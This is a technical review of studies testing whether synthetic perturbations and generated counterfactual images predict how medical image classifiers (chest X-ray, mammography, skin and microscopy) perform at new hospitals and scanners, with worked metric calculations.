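A uniform drop in scores can make a detector miss many more cases without changing its AUC. In an invented example, scores for X-rays with and without a finding follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are 1.3 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.82. A threshold halfway between the centres flags 74% of the X-rays with the finding and 26% of those without it. If all scores fall by half a standard deviation, the same threshold flags 56% and 13%. The AUC is still 0.82, but the detector now misses 44% of cases instead of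 26%.

The difference between DenseNet and ViT could still matter in Boston if images there differ from Stanford's in the ways the perturbations imitate. The closest the paper comes to evidence on this is the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged X-rays that really have the finding. For White patients in Boston, the two models again scored about the same, with DenseNet at 0.64 and ViT at 0.63 on "no finding", and 0.68 and 0.69 on pleural effusion.

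Models with equal F1 scores can make different errors, though. If 30% of X-rays have a finding, a model that flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest gets an F1 of about 0.71, and so does a model that flags 65% of those and 8% of the rest. F1 also depends on how common the finding is. The first model would score only 0.44 if 10% of X-rays had the finding. This dependence probably explains why F1 for "no finding" rose from 0.40 at Stanford to 0.64 in Boston while AUC fell.

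Islam and colleagues do not state how they chose the threshold or whether they used the same one for the Stanford (CheXpert) and Boston (MIMIC-CXR) images. Fitting a new threshold to the Boston images would have corrected the shift between hospitals that is at issue here. In their plots, true- and false-positive rates fluctuate on perturbed MIMIC-CXR images much as they do on CheXpert, so the models respond similarly to contrast or blur on both hospitals' images. However, the paper has no table showing the separate effect of moving from one hospital to the other at a fixed threshold.

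### Thresholds carried to another hospital

A later study shows how much AUC and performance at a fixed threshold can diverge. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a ViT on X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used the NIH X-rays to set a threshold for each finding, then applied the same thresholds to X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

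At Stanford, average AUC over eight shared findings fell modestly, from 0.857 to 0.824 for DenseNet and from 0.844 to 0.803 for ViT. In Hanoi, average AUC over ten findings rose by about 0.06 to 0.07 for both models, which Chapagai and colleagues attribute to cleaner labels. The thresholds transferred far worse. DenseNet's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% at the NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, where it detected only one of the 121 X-rays with oedema, although its AUC was still 0.83. ViT detected no oedema at Stanford, with an AUC of 0.76. Sensitivity rose for other findings, including atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), for which ViT's sensitivity went from 49.5% to 70.0%.

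ViT did worse at Stanford than would be expected if transformers' steadiness under perturbation protected their thresholds at a new hospital. But Chapagai and colleagues did not test either model on perturbed images, so it is not known whether their ViT was the steadier one. They trained both models on brightness and contrast changes of up to 15%, and the thresholds still failed. Stanford's X-rays differed in patients, viewing angles and labels as well as scanners, so isolating the scanner's effect would require the same patient's image as another scanner would render it.

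Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the transfer from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR with seven convolutional networks, keeping the thresholds set on CheXpert. Their models raised more false alarms at the second hospital, whereas the oedema detectors had missed more cases. ResNet-50's sensitivity, averaged over six labels, rose from 84% to 90%, while its specificity fell from 79% to 32%.

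AUC also fell in this study, from 0.828 to 0.563 for ResNet-50 and from 0.848 to 0.561 for DenseNet-161, a larger relative of the DenseNet in the stress-testing study. Islam and colleagues' pretrained DenseNet lost at most 0.06 in any patient group between the same two collections. Rafferty and Rajan used far fewer training images, only one viewing angle and a different set of labels. The drops in the two studies differ so much that I would not treat either as the effect of moving from Stanford to Boston.

 

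When the seven networks moved from Stanford to Boston, their order also nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between their AUCs at the two sites. The correlation differs for other pairs of hospitals. On ImageNet, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on new photographs so well that corruption scores added little to the prediction. Chest X-rays may leave more variation for those scores to explain. However, each network was trained only once, so some of the change in order could come from the random seed.

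### Changing the training instead of the images

Two of Islam and colleagues' experiments keep the architecture fixed and change how it is trained. Their results are easier to interpret than comparisons between architectures, which differ in many ways at once.

In one of them, they added gamma, contrast and brightness changes to the training images, which made DenseNet's error rates more stable under those same perturbations. Its results in Boston barely changed, though they should have improved if this stability carried over to real differences between hospitals. Across all five patient groups and both labels, DenseNet's AUC in Boston changed by at most 0.01 in either direction, and its F1 scores changed just as little. For example, its AUC for "no finding" in White patients went from 0.82 to 0.83.

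In the other experiment, Islam and colleagues started ViT from random weights instead of the usual ImageNet-pretrained ones, and its robustness to perturbation degraded substantially. But its AUC in Boston fell by at most 0.02, and for White patients by 0.01 on both labels, the same as at Stanford. The result also qualifies the advice to prefer transformers, since much of their advantage seems to depend on pretraining.

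Both results resemble the ImageNet case, in which training on distorted pictures added 17 points on corrupted images and almost nothing on new photographs. They are weaker evidence, because AUC is the measure least likely to change when scores shift. It would have been much more informative to measure sensitivity in Boston at Stanford's threshold, before and after the extra augmentation.

### Skin images from five familiar sites

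The same study includes 52,710 photographs of skin lesions from five sources, and its plots show that performance varies considerably between them. Islam and colleagues split the images 60/40 into training and test sets and do not describe holding out any source, so the model had apparently trained on images from every source it was tested on. The differences then reflect how difficult each source's lesions are, or how many training images it supplied, and cannot show how the model would perform on images from a new source.

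ViT was again much more stable than DenseNet under perturbation. Here it also classified unperturbed images better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.86 across patient groups compared with 0.70 to 0.80 for DenseNet, so it could have been more stable simply because it was the better model. Extra augmentation reduced robustness to some perturbations at some sites.

### The CXR-LT 2026 challenge

Public competitions can supply what these studies lack, namely many independently built models. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, describe one whose main task was to detect 30 findings on chest X-rays. They scored entries by mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a model ranks X-rays with a finding above those without it, averaged over findings. They also made one perturbed copy of each test image, enlarging or shrinking it by 10%, shifting it by 10% along each axis, and adding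 noise in half the cases. The six teams in the published summary scored as follows:

| Team | mAP, original | mAP, perturbed | Loss of mAP | F1, original | F1, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.585 | 0.529 | 0.056 | 0.352 | 0.254 |
| B | 0.483 | 0.443 | 0.040 | 0.316 | 0.256 |
| C | 0.460 | 0.433 | 0.027 | 0.450 | 0.394 |
| D | 0.430 | 0.393 | 0.037 | 0.248 | 0.212 |
| E | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
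| F | 0.236 | 0.188 | 0.048 | 0.235 | 0.210 |

The six teams rank in the same order on both sets of mAP scores, so ρ and τ both equal 1. Only B and C came close to changing places. Two unrelated orders of six teams would match exactly with probability 1 in 720, but this match is unsurprising because the original scores span 0.35 and the drops in score differ by less than 0.07.

The correlation cannot show whether performance under perturbation predicts performance at a new hospital, because the main task did not test models at one. The training images came from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and the test images came from PadChest-GR, a subset of PadChest with labels that radiologists had reviewed. The organisers removed patients who appeared in both sets, so this is a proper in-distribution test set.

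Under perturbation, the leading team's AUC fell by only 0.023, but its F1 fell by 0.098 and its average sensitivity dropped from 29.6% to 19.4%. These results seem to contradict Dong and colleagues' conclusion that perturbation mainly affects how models rank X-rays rather than decisions at a fixed threshold. In the stress tests on CheXpert, too, much of the change did not show up in AUC.

A smaller task did include a second hospital. Three teams had to recognise six rare findings without labelled examples, on 305 images from PadChest-GR and 79 from the NIH. None of the three lists NIH images among its pretraining data, so that hospital was apparently new to their models. Perturbation lowered mAP for all three teams on the two sets combined. The change of hospital raised it for all three:

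| Team | mAP, original | mAP, perturbed | mAP, PadChest-GR | mAP, NIH | AUC, PadChest-GR | AUC, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.432 | 0.360 | 0.436 | 0.514 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| B | 0.311 | 0.295 | 0.272 | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.629 |
| G | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.525 |

Measured by mAP, the perturbation test put the three teams in the right order but got the direction of change in their scores wrong. Three teams would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, so the match in order is weak evidence. The direction is also uncertain, because AUC rose for team A and fell for the other two. The organisers had screened the NIH images for rare findings, which may have favoured clear-cut cases, and scoliosis (a curved spine) appeared in 80% of the Spanish images but 35% of the American ones. With 79 images, three of them showing infarction and one showing osteopenia,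 a few X-rays can change these averages substantially.

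## Scanner changes in chest X-ray and mammography: perturbations against generated images

The tests between Stanford and Boston compared whole hospitals, but in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) narrowed the change to the scanner or the patients' sex. They measured how each classifier's performance changed on real images from another scanner, then checked how well two kinds of synthetic test predicted that change. One used ordinary perturbations, like those in the same group's earlier tests on CheXpert. The other used counterfactual images, which are generated versions of a patient's X-ray or mammogram as it might have looked from another scanner. This is the most direct comparison among the medical studies covered here, because it measures the real and predicted changes for the same classifiers on the same scale.

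### Matched images from another scanner

For chest X-rays, Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in PadChest, whose images come from a Philips scanner and an IDC scanner. They trained on one scanner's images and tested on the other's, in both directions. Using three architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16) with three random seeds each gave 18 classifiers. They repeated the experiment with patients' recorded sex instead of the scanner, and then changed both at once, which took 36 classifiers. All of the images came from one hospital in Alicante (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019), so the experiment tests a new scanner but not a new hospital.

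The mammograms came from EMBED, a large American collection, and the task was to sort them into four categories of breast density. Nine classifiers were trained on images from the Selenia Dimensions scanner, and each was tested on three other scanners, which gave 27 real changes in performance.

Pneumonia was three times as common among the Philips test images (6.1%) as among the IDC ones (2.0%). Stammel and colleagues measured performance on chest X-rays by average precision (AP). A model that ranks X-rays at random gets an AP about equal to the share of X-rays with the disease. Without a correction, a classifier moved from Philips to IDC would lose AP simply because pneumonia was rarer there. They therefore sampled the real test images from the new scanner to match the old scanner's mix of pneumonia and age groups. For mammograms, they matched the density categories.

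The matching removed much of the data. The real IDC set shrank to 2,542 images with 153 cases of pneumonia, and one of the sets for the combined shift had only 54 cases. Matching also left other differences between the two scanners' patients, such as how severe the pneumonia was or why the doctor had ordered the X-ray.

The five perturbations were gamma correction (γ = 1.7), higher contrast (a factor of 1.7), higher brightness (1.5), sharpening (2.5) and Gaussian blur (σ = 1.5). Each had a single severity, the same for every model and every shift. These settings are stronger than those developers typically use in training, but the classifiers had already been trained on images with blur and altered colours.

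### Making a counterfactual image

A simple formula can blur an image, but rendering a Philips X-ray as an IDC one requires a model of how the scanner affects the image. Stammel and colleagues used a hierarchical variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses the image into several layers of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. The decoder also receives the scanner's name and, for PadChest, the patient's sex. Because the decoder gets the scanner's name separately, the latent variables can hold less information about the scanner and describe the patient instead.

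The procedure follows De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, and has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** The encoder infers the latent variables $z$ from the image $x$ and its true labels $a$. From these, the decoder predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pixel. The residual $\epsilon=(x-\mu(z,a))/\sigma(z,a)$ records the detail that the reconstruction missed.
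2. **Action.** The researcher replaces the label, for example Philips with IDC, which gives new labels $\tilde a$.
3. **Prediction.** The decoder runs again with the same $z$ and the new labels, and the program adds the old residual back:

$$\tilde x=\mu(z,\tilde a)+\sigma(z,\tilde a)\,\epsilon .$$

In an invented example, a pixel has a brightness of 0.62. If the decoder predicts a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10 under the Philips label, the residual is (0.62 − 0.60) / 0.10 = 0.2. If it predicts a mean of 0.50 and the same standard deviation under the IDC label, the counterfactual pixel is 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.52. The pixel gets darker because the predicted mean is lower under the IDC label, but it keeps its deviation of 0.02 from the reconstruction.

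Researchers can check generated images in several ways without a real image of the same patient from the other scanner. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) describes two of them. Composition measures how much the output differs from the original when the label stays the same. Reversibility measures how much it differs after the label is changed and then changed back. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) compared several families of generator, and Stammel and colleagues cite its results as their reason for choosing the one they used.

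A third check is whether a scanner classifier identifies the new image as coming from the target scanner. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, trained an earlier generator of the same type on the same two collections. The classifier assigned its images to the target scanner 94% of the time on PadChest and 77% of the time on EMBED. The generator also learned a scanner difference that contrast changes cannot reproduce. In PadChest, only IDC images have text imprinted on them, and only some of those, so the generator removed text when converting IDC images to Philips and could add it when converting Philips images to IDC. However, this check does not show whether a faint sign of pneumonia survived the conversion.

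It is harder to decide which features belong to the scanner and which to the patient. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues note that in the standard form of this model, different sets of latent variables can explain the same images equally well. They reduce the ambiguity by making the latent variables' expected distribution depend on the labels, but the causal assumptions must still be right. Stammel and colleagues assume that scanner and sex influence the image independently, but acknowledge that such assumptions may fail in practice. In PadChest, the Philips patients were more often ill. A generator trained on these images could learn that IDC images tend to show healthier lungs, and so make a patient look healthier when it is meant to change only the scanner.

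### Results by shift

Stammel and colleagues compared predicted and real changes by correlation, by how often the two had the same sign, and by the average size of the error. The correlations pool all classifiers and both directions of each shift (for EMBED, all three scanners).

| Shift | Changes compared | Counterfactuals, r | Counterfactuals, τ | Right direction | Best perturbation, r | Best perturbation, τ |
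|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, PadChest | 18 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Sex, PadChest | 18 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 83% | about 0.47 | 0.36 or less |
| Scanner and sex, PadChest | 36 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 100% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Scanner, EMBED | 27 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 96% | lower | lower |

The counterfactuals scored higher than the perturbations on every correlation. Classifiers trained on IDC images lost considerable AP on Philips images. The counterfactuals closely predicted this loss, while all the perturbations underestimated it. Classifiers trained on Philips images had higher AP on IDC images, and only the counterfactuals predicted a gain. Changing the patients' sex had smaller and less regular effects. No method consistently predicted the results on female patients, but the counterfactuals predicted the losses on male patients better than the perturbations did.

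The average errors give a more mixed picture. They are in units of AP for PadChest and of AUC for EMBED, and each row names the group on which Stammel and colleagues tested the classifiers:

| Tested on | Gamma | Contrast | Brightness | Sharpness | Blur | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.027 | **0.013** |
| Female | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.025 | **0.011** |
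| IDC | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.086 | 0.041 | **0.031** | 0.032 |
| Philips | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.045 | **0.017** |
| Philips, male | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.016 | **0.003** |
| Philips, female | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.018 | **0.008** |
| IDC, male | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.041 | 0.017 | **0.009** |
| IDC, female | 0.084 | 0.097 | 0.118 | 0.083 | 0.122 | **0.032** |
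| Senograph 2000D | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.039 | **0.031** |
| Lorad Selenia | 0.006 | **0.004** | 0.005 | **0.004** | **0.004** | 0.007 |
| Clearview CSm | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.018 | **0.003** |

The counterfactuals had the smallest error in nine of the eleven rows. Blur had a slightly smaller error on IDC, and all five perturbations had smaller errors on the Lorad scanner. On the Senograph 2000D, the counterfactuals' lead over gamma correction was only 0.002, much less than the spread between classifiers. Their advantage was clearest on Philips, on Clearview and in the combined shifts.

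The perturbations predicted almost no loss on any of the mammography scanners. This was nearly correct for Lorad, probably because the real loss there was small. A test that always predicts a small change will look accurate on scanners where the real change is small, and a hospital can't know beforehand which scanners those are.

### Why the perturbations missed the gain on IDC

Performance fell in one direction and rose in the other, which is not surprising because moving from Philips to IDC reverses the change from IDC to Philips. A fixed perturbation is the same in both directions. Stammel and colleagues blurred Philips images to predict performance on IDC, and blurred IDC images by the same amount to predict performance on Philips, without using any information about the target scanner in either case.

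Perturbations can raise a score, as blur did in Basu's spleen scans, but such a gain depends on the original images and gives no information about the new scanner. A different severity would not have solved the problem either, because if stronger blur lowers AP more, the prediction moves closer to the real loss on Philips but further from the real gain on IDC.

The counterfactuals predicted the direction of the change on IDC but not its size. The paper gives the individual changes only in bar charts, but its table of errors allows a rough estimate of the gain. If blur predicted no gain on average, as the paper's text implies, the real gain averaged at most 0.031, since a larger gain would have given blur a larger error. The counterfactuals' error was 0.032, about as large as the gain itself, so a forecast of no change would have been roughly as close.

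It is also unclear why pneumonia was easier to detect on IDC images. The scanner may produce clearer images. But if the generator did make Philips patients look healthier, the X-rays without pneumonia may have had fewer confusing abnormalities, which could have contributed to the predicted gain. A radiologist could look for this by comparing the original and generated images, a review that Stammel and colleagues list as future work.

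### Pooled correlations and the order of models

Pooling scanners can greatly inflate correlations like these. In an invented example, three classifiers change by −0.07, −0.06 and −0.05 on one scanner, and three others change by +0.03, +0.04 and +0.05 on another. A synthetic test predicts −0.05, −0.06 and −0.07 for the first three and +0.05, +0.04 and +0.03 for the others. The test reverses the order on both scanners, yet the pooled r is 0.95, the predicted direction is right for every classifier, and the average error is only 0.013. Kendall's τ is lower, at 0.20. It is still positive because nine of the 15 pairs compare classifiers on different scanners, and the test orders all nine correctly.

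The same thing may have happened in the PadChest scanner experiment. Stammel and colleagues do not report within-shift rankings, but the group sizes allow a check that is not in their paper. Eighteen classifiers form 153 pairs, of which 81 compare classifiers tested on different scanners and 72 compare classifiers tested on the same one. Assume that every classifier tested on Philips lost AP and every one tested on IDC gained, both in reality and in the prediction. All 81 pairs across scanners then agree. If the 72 pairs within scanners show no agreement beyond chance, τ is

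$$\tau=\frac{81+0}{153}=0.53 .$$

The reported τ was 0.49. Under this assumption, the average τ within scanners would be about −0.08, so the scanner result needn't reflect any ability to rank classifiers on a given scanner. The assumption fits the paper's description, in which performance fell on Philips and rose on IDC, and the counterfactuals had the right sign every time. A single exception would hardly matter, because 80 pairs would still agree automatically if one classifier lost AP on IDC and the counterfactuals predicted that loss.

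Sharpening was the best perturbation in this experiment, with a pooled τ of only 0.13, but it may have ranked classifiers better within a single scanner. It predicted no gain on IDC, so it was unlikely to order pairs across scanners correctly. If it ordered half of those pairs correctly, a pooled τ of 0.13 implies an average τ of about 0.28 within scanners. A developer choosing between two models for a Philips scanner can't tell from the pooled figures which test to use.

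The sex experiment gives better evidence of within-shift ranking. It also had two groups of nine, so agreement across groups can contribute at most 0.53 to its τ of 0.70, and the average τ within groups must be at least about 0.35. The combined shift had four groups of nine, so agreement across groups can contribute at most 486/630, or 0.77, to its τ of 0.83, and the average τ within groups must be at least about 0.25.

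Some of that agreement could arise because Stammel and colleagues subtracted the same in-distribution AP from the scores on real and counterfactual images. A classifier that happened to do well on the in-distribution test set would therefore show a larger loss on both. If all three scores varied independently and by equal amounts, the two changes would still have a correlation of 0.5, or a τ of about 0.33 for normally distributed values. Scores of the same classifier are seldom independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. The shared subtraction would also have raised the agreement for perturbations, which was still lower than for counterfactual images.

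A model that loses more AP on a new scanner can still have the higher AP there, so ranking models by their change in AP may not identify the best one. Someone choosing a model needs its predicted AP on the new scanner, and the correlation between predicted and real AP across the nine classifiers in each group would directly show how closely those predictions track real AP.

### Which mammography scanner is worse?

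Pooling creates a different problem in the mammography experiment. All three target scanners share the same 5,000 in-distribution test images, so a perturbation yields one predicted change per classifier, the same for all three scanners. The counterfactual test produces a separate prediction for each scanner, which gives it an advantage in any correlation pooled over scanners.

Counterfactuals can predict a different loss for each scanner, but their errors suggest that they ranked two of the scanners in the wrong order. A perturbation predicts the same loss for every scanner, so if it underestimated the loss on both of these, the difference between its errors equals the difference between the real losses. This calculation, which again is not in the paper, implies that AUC fell by about 0.02 more on the Senograph 2000D than on the Clearview. All five perturbations give 0.020 or 0.021. The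 counterfactuals underestimated the loss on the Senograph by about 0.031 and were within 0.003 on the Clearview, so they must have predicted a loss about 0.01 smaller on the Senograph than on the Clearview. A hospital using them to decide which of the two scanners needed more caution would have chosen the wrong one.

The same figures are more encouraging about ranking classifiers. If the counterfactuals had ordered every Lorad result correctly against those from the other scanners, these pairs would contribute 0.46 to the pooled τ. Comparisons between Senograph and Clearview probably added nothing, since the predicted order was wrong on average. If so, the reported τ of 0.53 means that the counterfactuals ranked classifiers tested on the same scanner with an average τ of at least about 0.2.

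Nearly a quarter of the mammograms from Roschewitz and colleagues' earlier generator did not pass for images from the target scanner. About 90% of EMBED's images came from the Selenia Dimensions, so the generator had few examples from other scanners. If the newer generator also changes some images only partway, its predicted losses will be too small, which could explain the underestimate on the Senograph. Three target scanners are too few to test this explanation. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also uses EMBED, with six shifted test sets that include synthetic 2D images from the Selenia Dimensions, so a larger comparison would be possible without collecting new mammograms.

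### Images the generator must already have

Stammel and colleagues trained their generator on images from every scanner in the experiment, including the target scanner, but used no diagnoses and no patients from the test sets. The method can therefore help a hospital that has plenty of images from a scanner but few reliable labels. It can't predict performance on a device that has produced no images yet, and Stammel and colleagues limit their claim to shifts represented in the generator's training data.

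The perturbations were made without these images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a generative model. Part of the generator's advantage may come from information about the target scanner. A simpler test, with no causal model, could adjust each image's distribution of grey levels to match the target scanner's images. If it predicted the gain on IDC as well as the generator did, most hospitals would have little reason to train a generator. Stammel and colleagues describe their perturbations as non-exhaustive examples of common stress tests. They tried only one severity and acknowledge that the best one probably varies between perturbations, datasets and models.

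The label for the change can also be misleading. Stammel and colleagues warn that when the generator changes a patient's recorded sex, it may also change features that are correlated with sex in the data, such as positioning. The same warning applies to a scanner that a hospital used for a different group of patients, as the difference in pneumonia rates suggests happened here.

### RadEdit

Other tests that use generated images change the disease but not the scanner. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) edits chest X-rays with a diffusion model, a network that creates images by removing noise in small steps, guided here by a text description. One mask marks the region to edit, and another marks what must stay the same. Without these masks, a model prompted to remove a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) often removed the chest drain too, because the two usually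 occur together in the training images.

They used this to expose classifiers that rely on shortcuts. For COVID-19, they trained a weak model on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so it could succeed by recognising the source. They then removed the signs of COVID-19 from positive images but kept the features that identified the source. For pneumothorax, they removed the condition and left the drain, which creates a manifestation shift because the drain no longer accompanies the disease. In both cases, a stronger model trained on more suitable data served as a control.

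| Task | Model | Accuracy, original test set (%) | Accuracy, edited images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Weak | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19 | Strong | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Pneumothorax | Weak | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax | Strong | 93.7 | 81.7 |

The weak model scores almost 25 points higher than the strong one on the original COVID-19 test set, but 70 points lower on the edited images. Blur or altered contrast would probably not reveal this reversal, since they leave the disease and the marks of the source together in the image. However, the accuracies on edited images cover only negatives, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%.

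The strong models' results make it unlikely that poor editing alone caused the weak models to fail, but they do not establish how much worse the weak models would perform on real images. Pérez-García and colleagues caution that a performance change on edited images may not match real-world performance, and they did not compare the edited sets with real shifted ones. For pneumothorax, the original test set had only 16 real images with a drain and no pneumothorax. For COVID-19, a real comparison was possible because they had 1,914 negative X-rays that the weak model had not trained on and that came from the same source as the positives, but they used these only to train and tune the strong model.

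## Confidence scores and visual question answering under both kinds of shift

A hospital can tolerate some wrong predictions if it knows which ones a doctor should check. Most models give each prediction a confidence score, so the hospital can accept the confident predictions and have a doctor check the rest. Errors with high confidence scores get past this filter. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) call these errors silent failures in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*. They compared nine ways of computing the confidence score, both on corrupted images and on images from hospitals or imaging batches that were not in the model's training data.

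The study ranks confidence-scoring methods rather than classifiers. But its main table gives results for all nine methods under both kinds of shift, so readers can calculate how well the two rankings agree.

### Measuring silent failures

Suppose a hospital accepts only predictions whose confidence is at least $\tau$. The coverage is the share of predictions it accepts, and the selective risk is the error rate among those. With $\kappa_i$ for the confidence on image $i$, and $r_i$ equal to 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right,

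$$C(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}(\kappa_i\ge\tau),\qquad R(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,\mathbb{I}(\kappa_i\ge\tau)}{\sum_i \mathbb{I}(\kappa_i\ge\tau)} .$$

Lowering the threshold step by step until coverage reaches 100% gives a curve of risk against coverage. The area under this risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk across coverage levels, so lower is better.

Suppose a classifier gets four out of five images right, and a hospital accepts its predictions one at a time, starting with the most confident. If the classifier is least confident about the image it gets wrong, the error rate among accepted images is 0 for the first four steps and 1/5 at the fifth. The AURC is the average over the five steps, 0.04. If the classifier is most confident about that image, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the AURC is 0.46. Accuracy is 80% in both cases. With random confidence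 scores, the AURC would on average equal the overall error rate, 0.20.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend AURC because it counts both the classifier's errors and the confidence score's ability to flag them. Some confidence methods change how the classifier trains, so a measure of flagging alone could favor a method that makes the classifier commit extra errors that are easy to spot. But a ranking by AURC mixes the robustness of the classifier with the quality of its confidence scores.

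### Nine methods on four kinds of image

Five of the nine methods use the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier. One of these takes the highest probability from a single run, and another takes the entropy of all the probabilities from a single run. The other three run the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and combine the outputs. ConfidNet adds a second network that estimates the probability assigned to the correct class. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an option to abstain and yields two scores, the learned tendency to abstain and the highest probability with dropout. The last method, by DeVries and Taylor, trains the network to output its own confidence score.

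For the synthetic test, Bungert and colleagues changed brightness and added motion blur, elastic distortion and Gaussian noise at several intensities. They made the real shifts by holding out part of each dataset:

- **Chest X-rays.** They pooled CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and the NIH collection, and held out either the NIH or the CheXpert images.
- **Skin lesions.** They combined four public collections and held out the images from either Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York or Hospital Clínic Barcelona. In a separate test of manifestation shift, they held out two lesion subtypes, one benign and one malignant.
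- **Cell microscopy.** They held out 10 of 51 imaging batches.
- **Lung nodules on CT.** They held out nodules with a spiky surface, or nodules with low texture ratings. Both are manifestation shifts.

The paper reports no rank correlations, so those below were calculated from its table of AURC values, with tied methods given the average of their ranks. The last three columns give the AURC, in percent, of the simplest method, which uses the highest probability from a single run as its confidence score.

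| Images and real shift | ρ, corruption and real shift | ρ, in-distribution and real shift | AURC, in-distribution | AURC, corrupted | AURC, real shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, new collection | 0.95 | 0.26 | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 |
| Skin, new hospital | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.544 | 0.913 | 0.799 |
| Cell microscopy, new batches | 0.16 | 0.10 | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 |
| Skin, new subtypes | −0.56 | −0.28 | 0.544 | 0.913 | 49.3 |
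| Lung nodules, new appearance | 0.81 | −0.51 | 6.69 | 8.18 | 12.1 |

The first two rows are the most favourable medical evidence so far for ranking by corruption. In four of the five rows, the ranking under corruption was closer to the ranking under real shift than the in-distribution ranking was, so it added information beyond the ordinary test set.

The sizes of the changes agree much less well. On chest X-rays, corruption raised the AURC by 3.3 points and a new collection raised it by 7.8. In microscopy, corruption had the larger effect, at 42.3 points compared with 19.1 on the new batches. Every method did worse under every shift in the table, so these results can't show whether corruption would predict an improvement.

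### Which methods produce the 0.95

The ranks for chest X-rays, in brackets after each AURC, show where the agreement comes from:

| Method | In-distribution | Corrupted | New collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 15.3 (7) | 18.6 (6) | 23.1 (5) |
| Entropy | 15.5 (8) | 18.9 (7) | 23.6 (7) |
| Dropout, highest probability | 14.9 (3) | 17.9 (1) | 22.1 (1) |
| Dropout, entropy | 15.1 (5) | 18.2 (2.5) | 22.7 (2.5) |
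| Dropout, expected entropy | 15.1 (5) | 18.2 (2.5) | 22.7 (2.5) |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 (5) | 18.5 (5) | 22.8 (4) |
| Deep Gamblers, highest probability | 14.4 (1) | 19.0 (8) | 24.4 (8) |
| Deep Gamblers, abstention | 19.4 (9) | 26.5 (9) | 32.8 (9) |
| DeVries and Taylor | 14.7 (2) | 18.4 (4) | 23.5 (6) |

Between the last two columns, the squared rank differences sum to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/720 = 0.95. The five methods based on an ordinary classifier keep the same order in all three columns, so the in-distribution test ranks them just as well as the corruption test. The corruption test better predicted the full ranking on the new collections because of two other methods. Deep Gamblers, with the highest probability as its confidence score, came first in-distribution and eighth on both shifted tests. The method of DeVries and Taylor dropped from second in-distribution to fourth under corruption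 and sixth on the new collections.

Without that Deep Gamblers row, the correlation between the in-distribution and real orders rises from 0.26 to 0.61. Without either method, it is 0.97. The corruption test's advantage on chest X-rays therefore depends on two methods that led in-distribution but lost that lead under shift. A robustness test should catch such methods, but two cases are weak evidence that this one does so reliably. Both methods also change how the classifier trains, so they may have fallen because the classifier became less robust rather than because the confidence scores got worse.

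The nine rows are also not fully independent, and probably come from only a few separately trained networks. For skin lesions, the five methods based on an ordinary classifier have identical AURCs to three digits. Highest probability and entropy must tie because they always rank images the same way when there are two classes. Dropout ties with them too, which suggests it had almost no effect. The perfect correlation for new hospitals is therefore based on five distinct results. Two unrelated orderings of five results have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly, so this is still fairly strong evidence of agreement.

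### When the corruption order failed

In cell microscopy, ConfidNet and the method of DeVries and Taylor rank worst both under corruption and on new batches. The order of the other seven methods almost reverses between the two tests (ρ = −0.82). The two Deep Gamblers scores came first and second both in-distribution and under corruption, but sixth and seventh on new batches. The corruption test did not predict this drop, although it had revealed a similarly fragile lead on chest X-rays.

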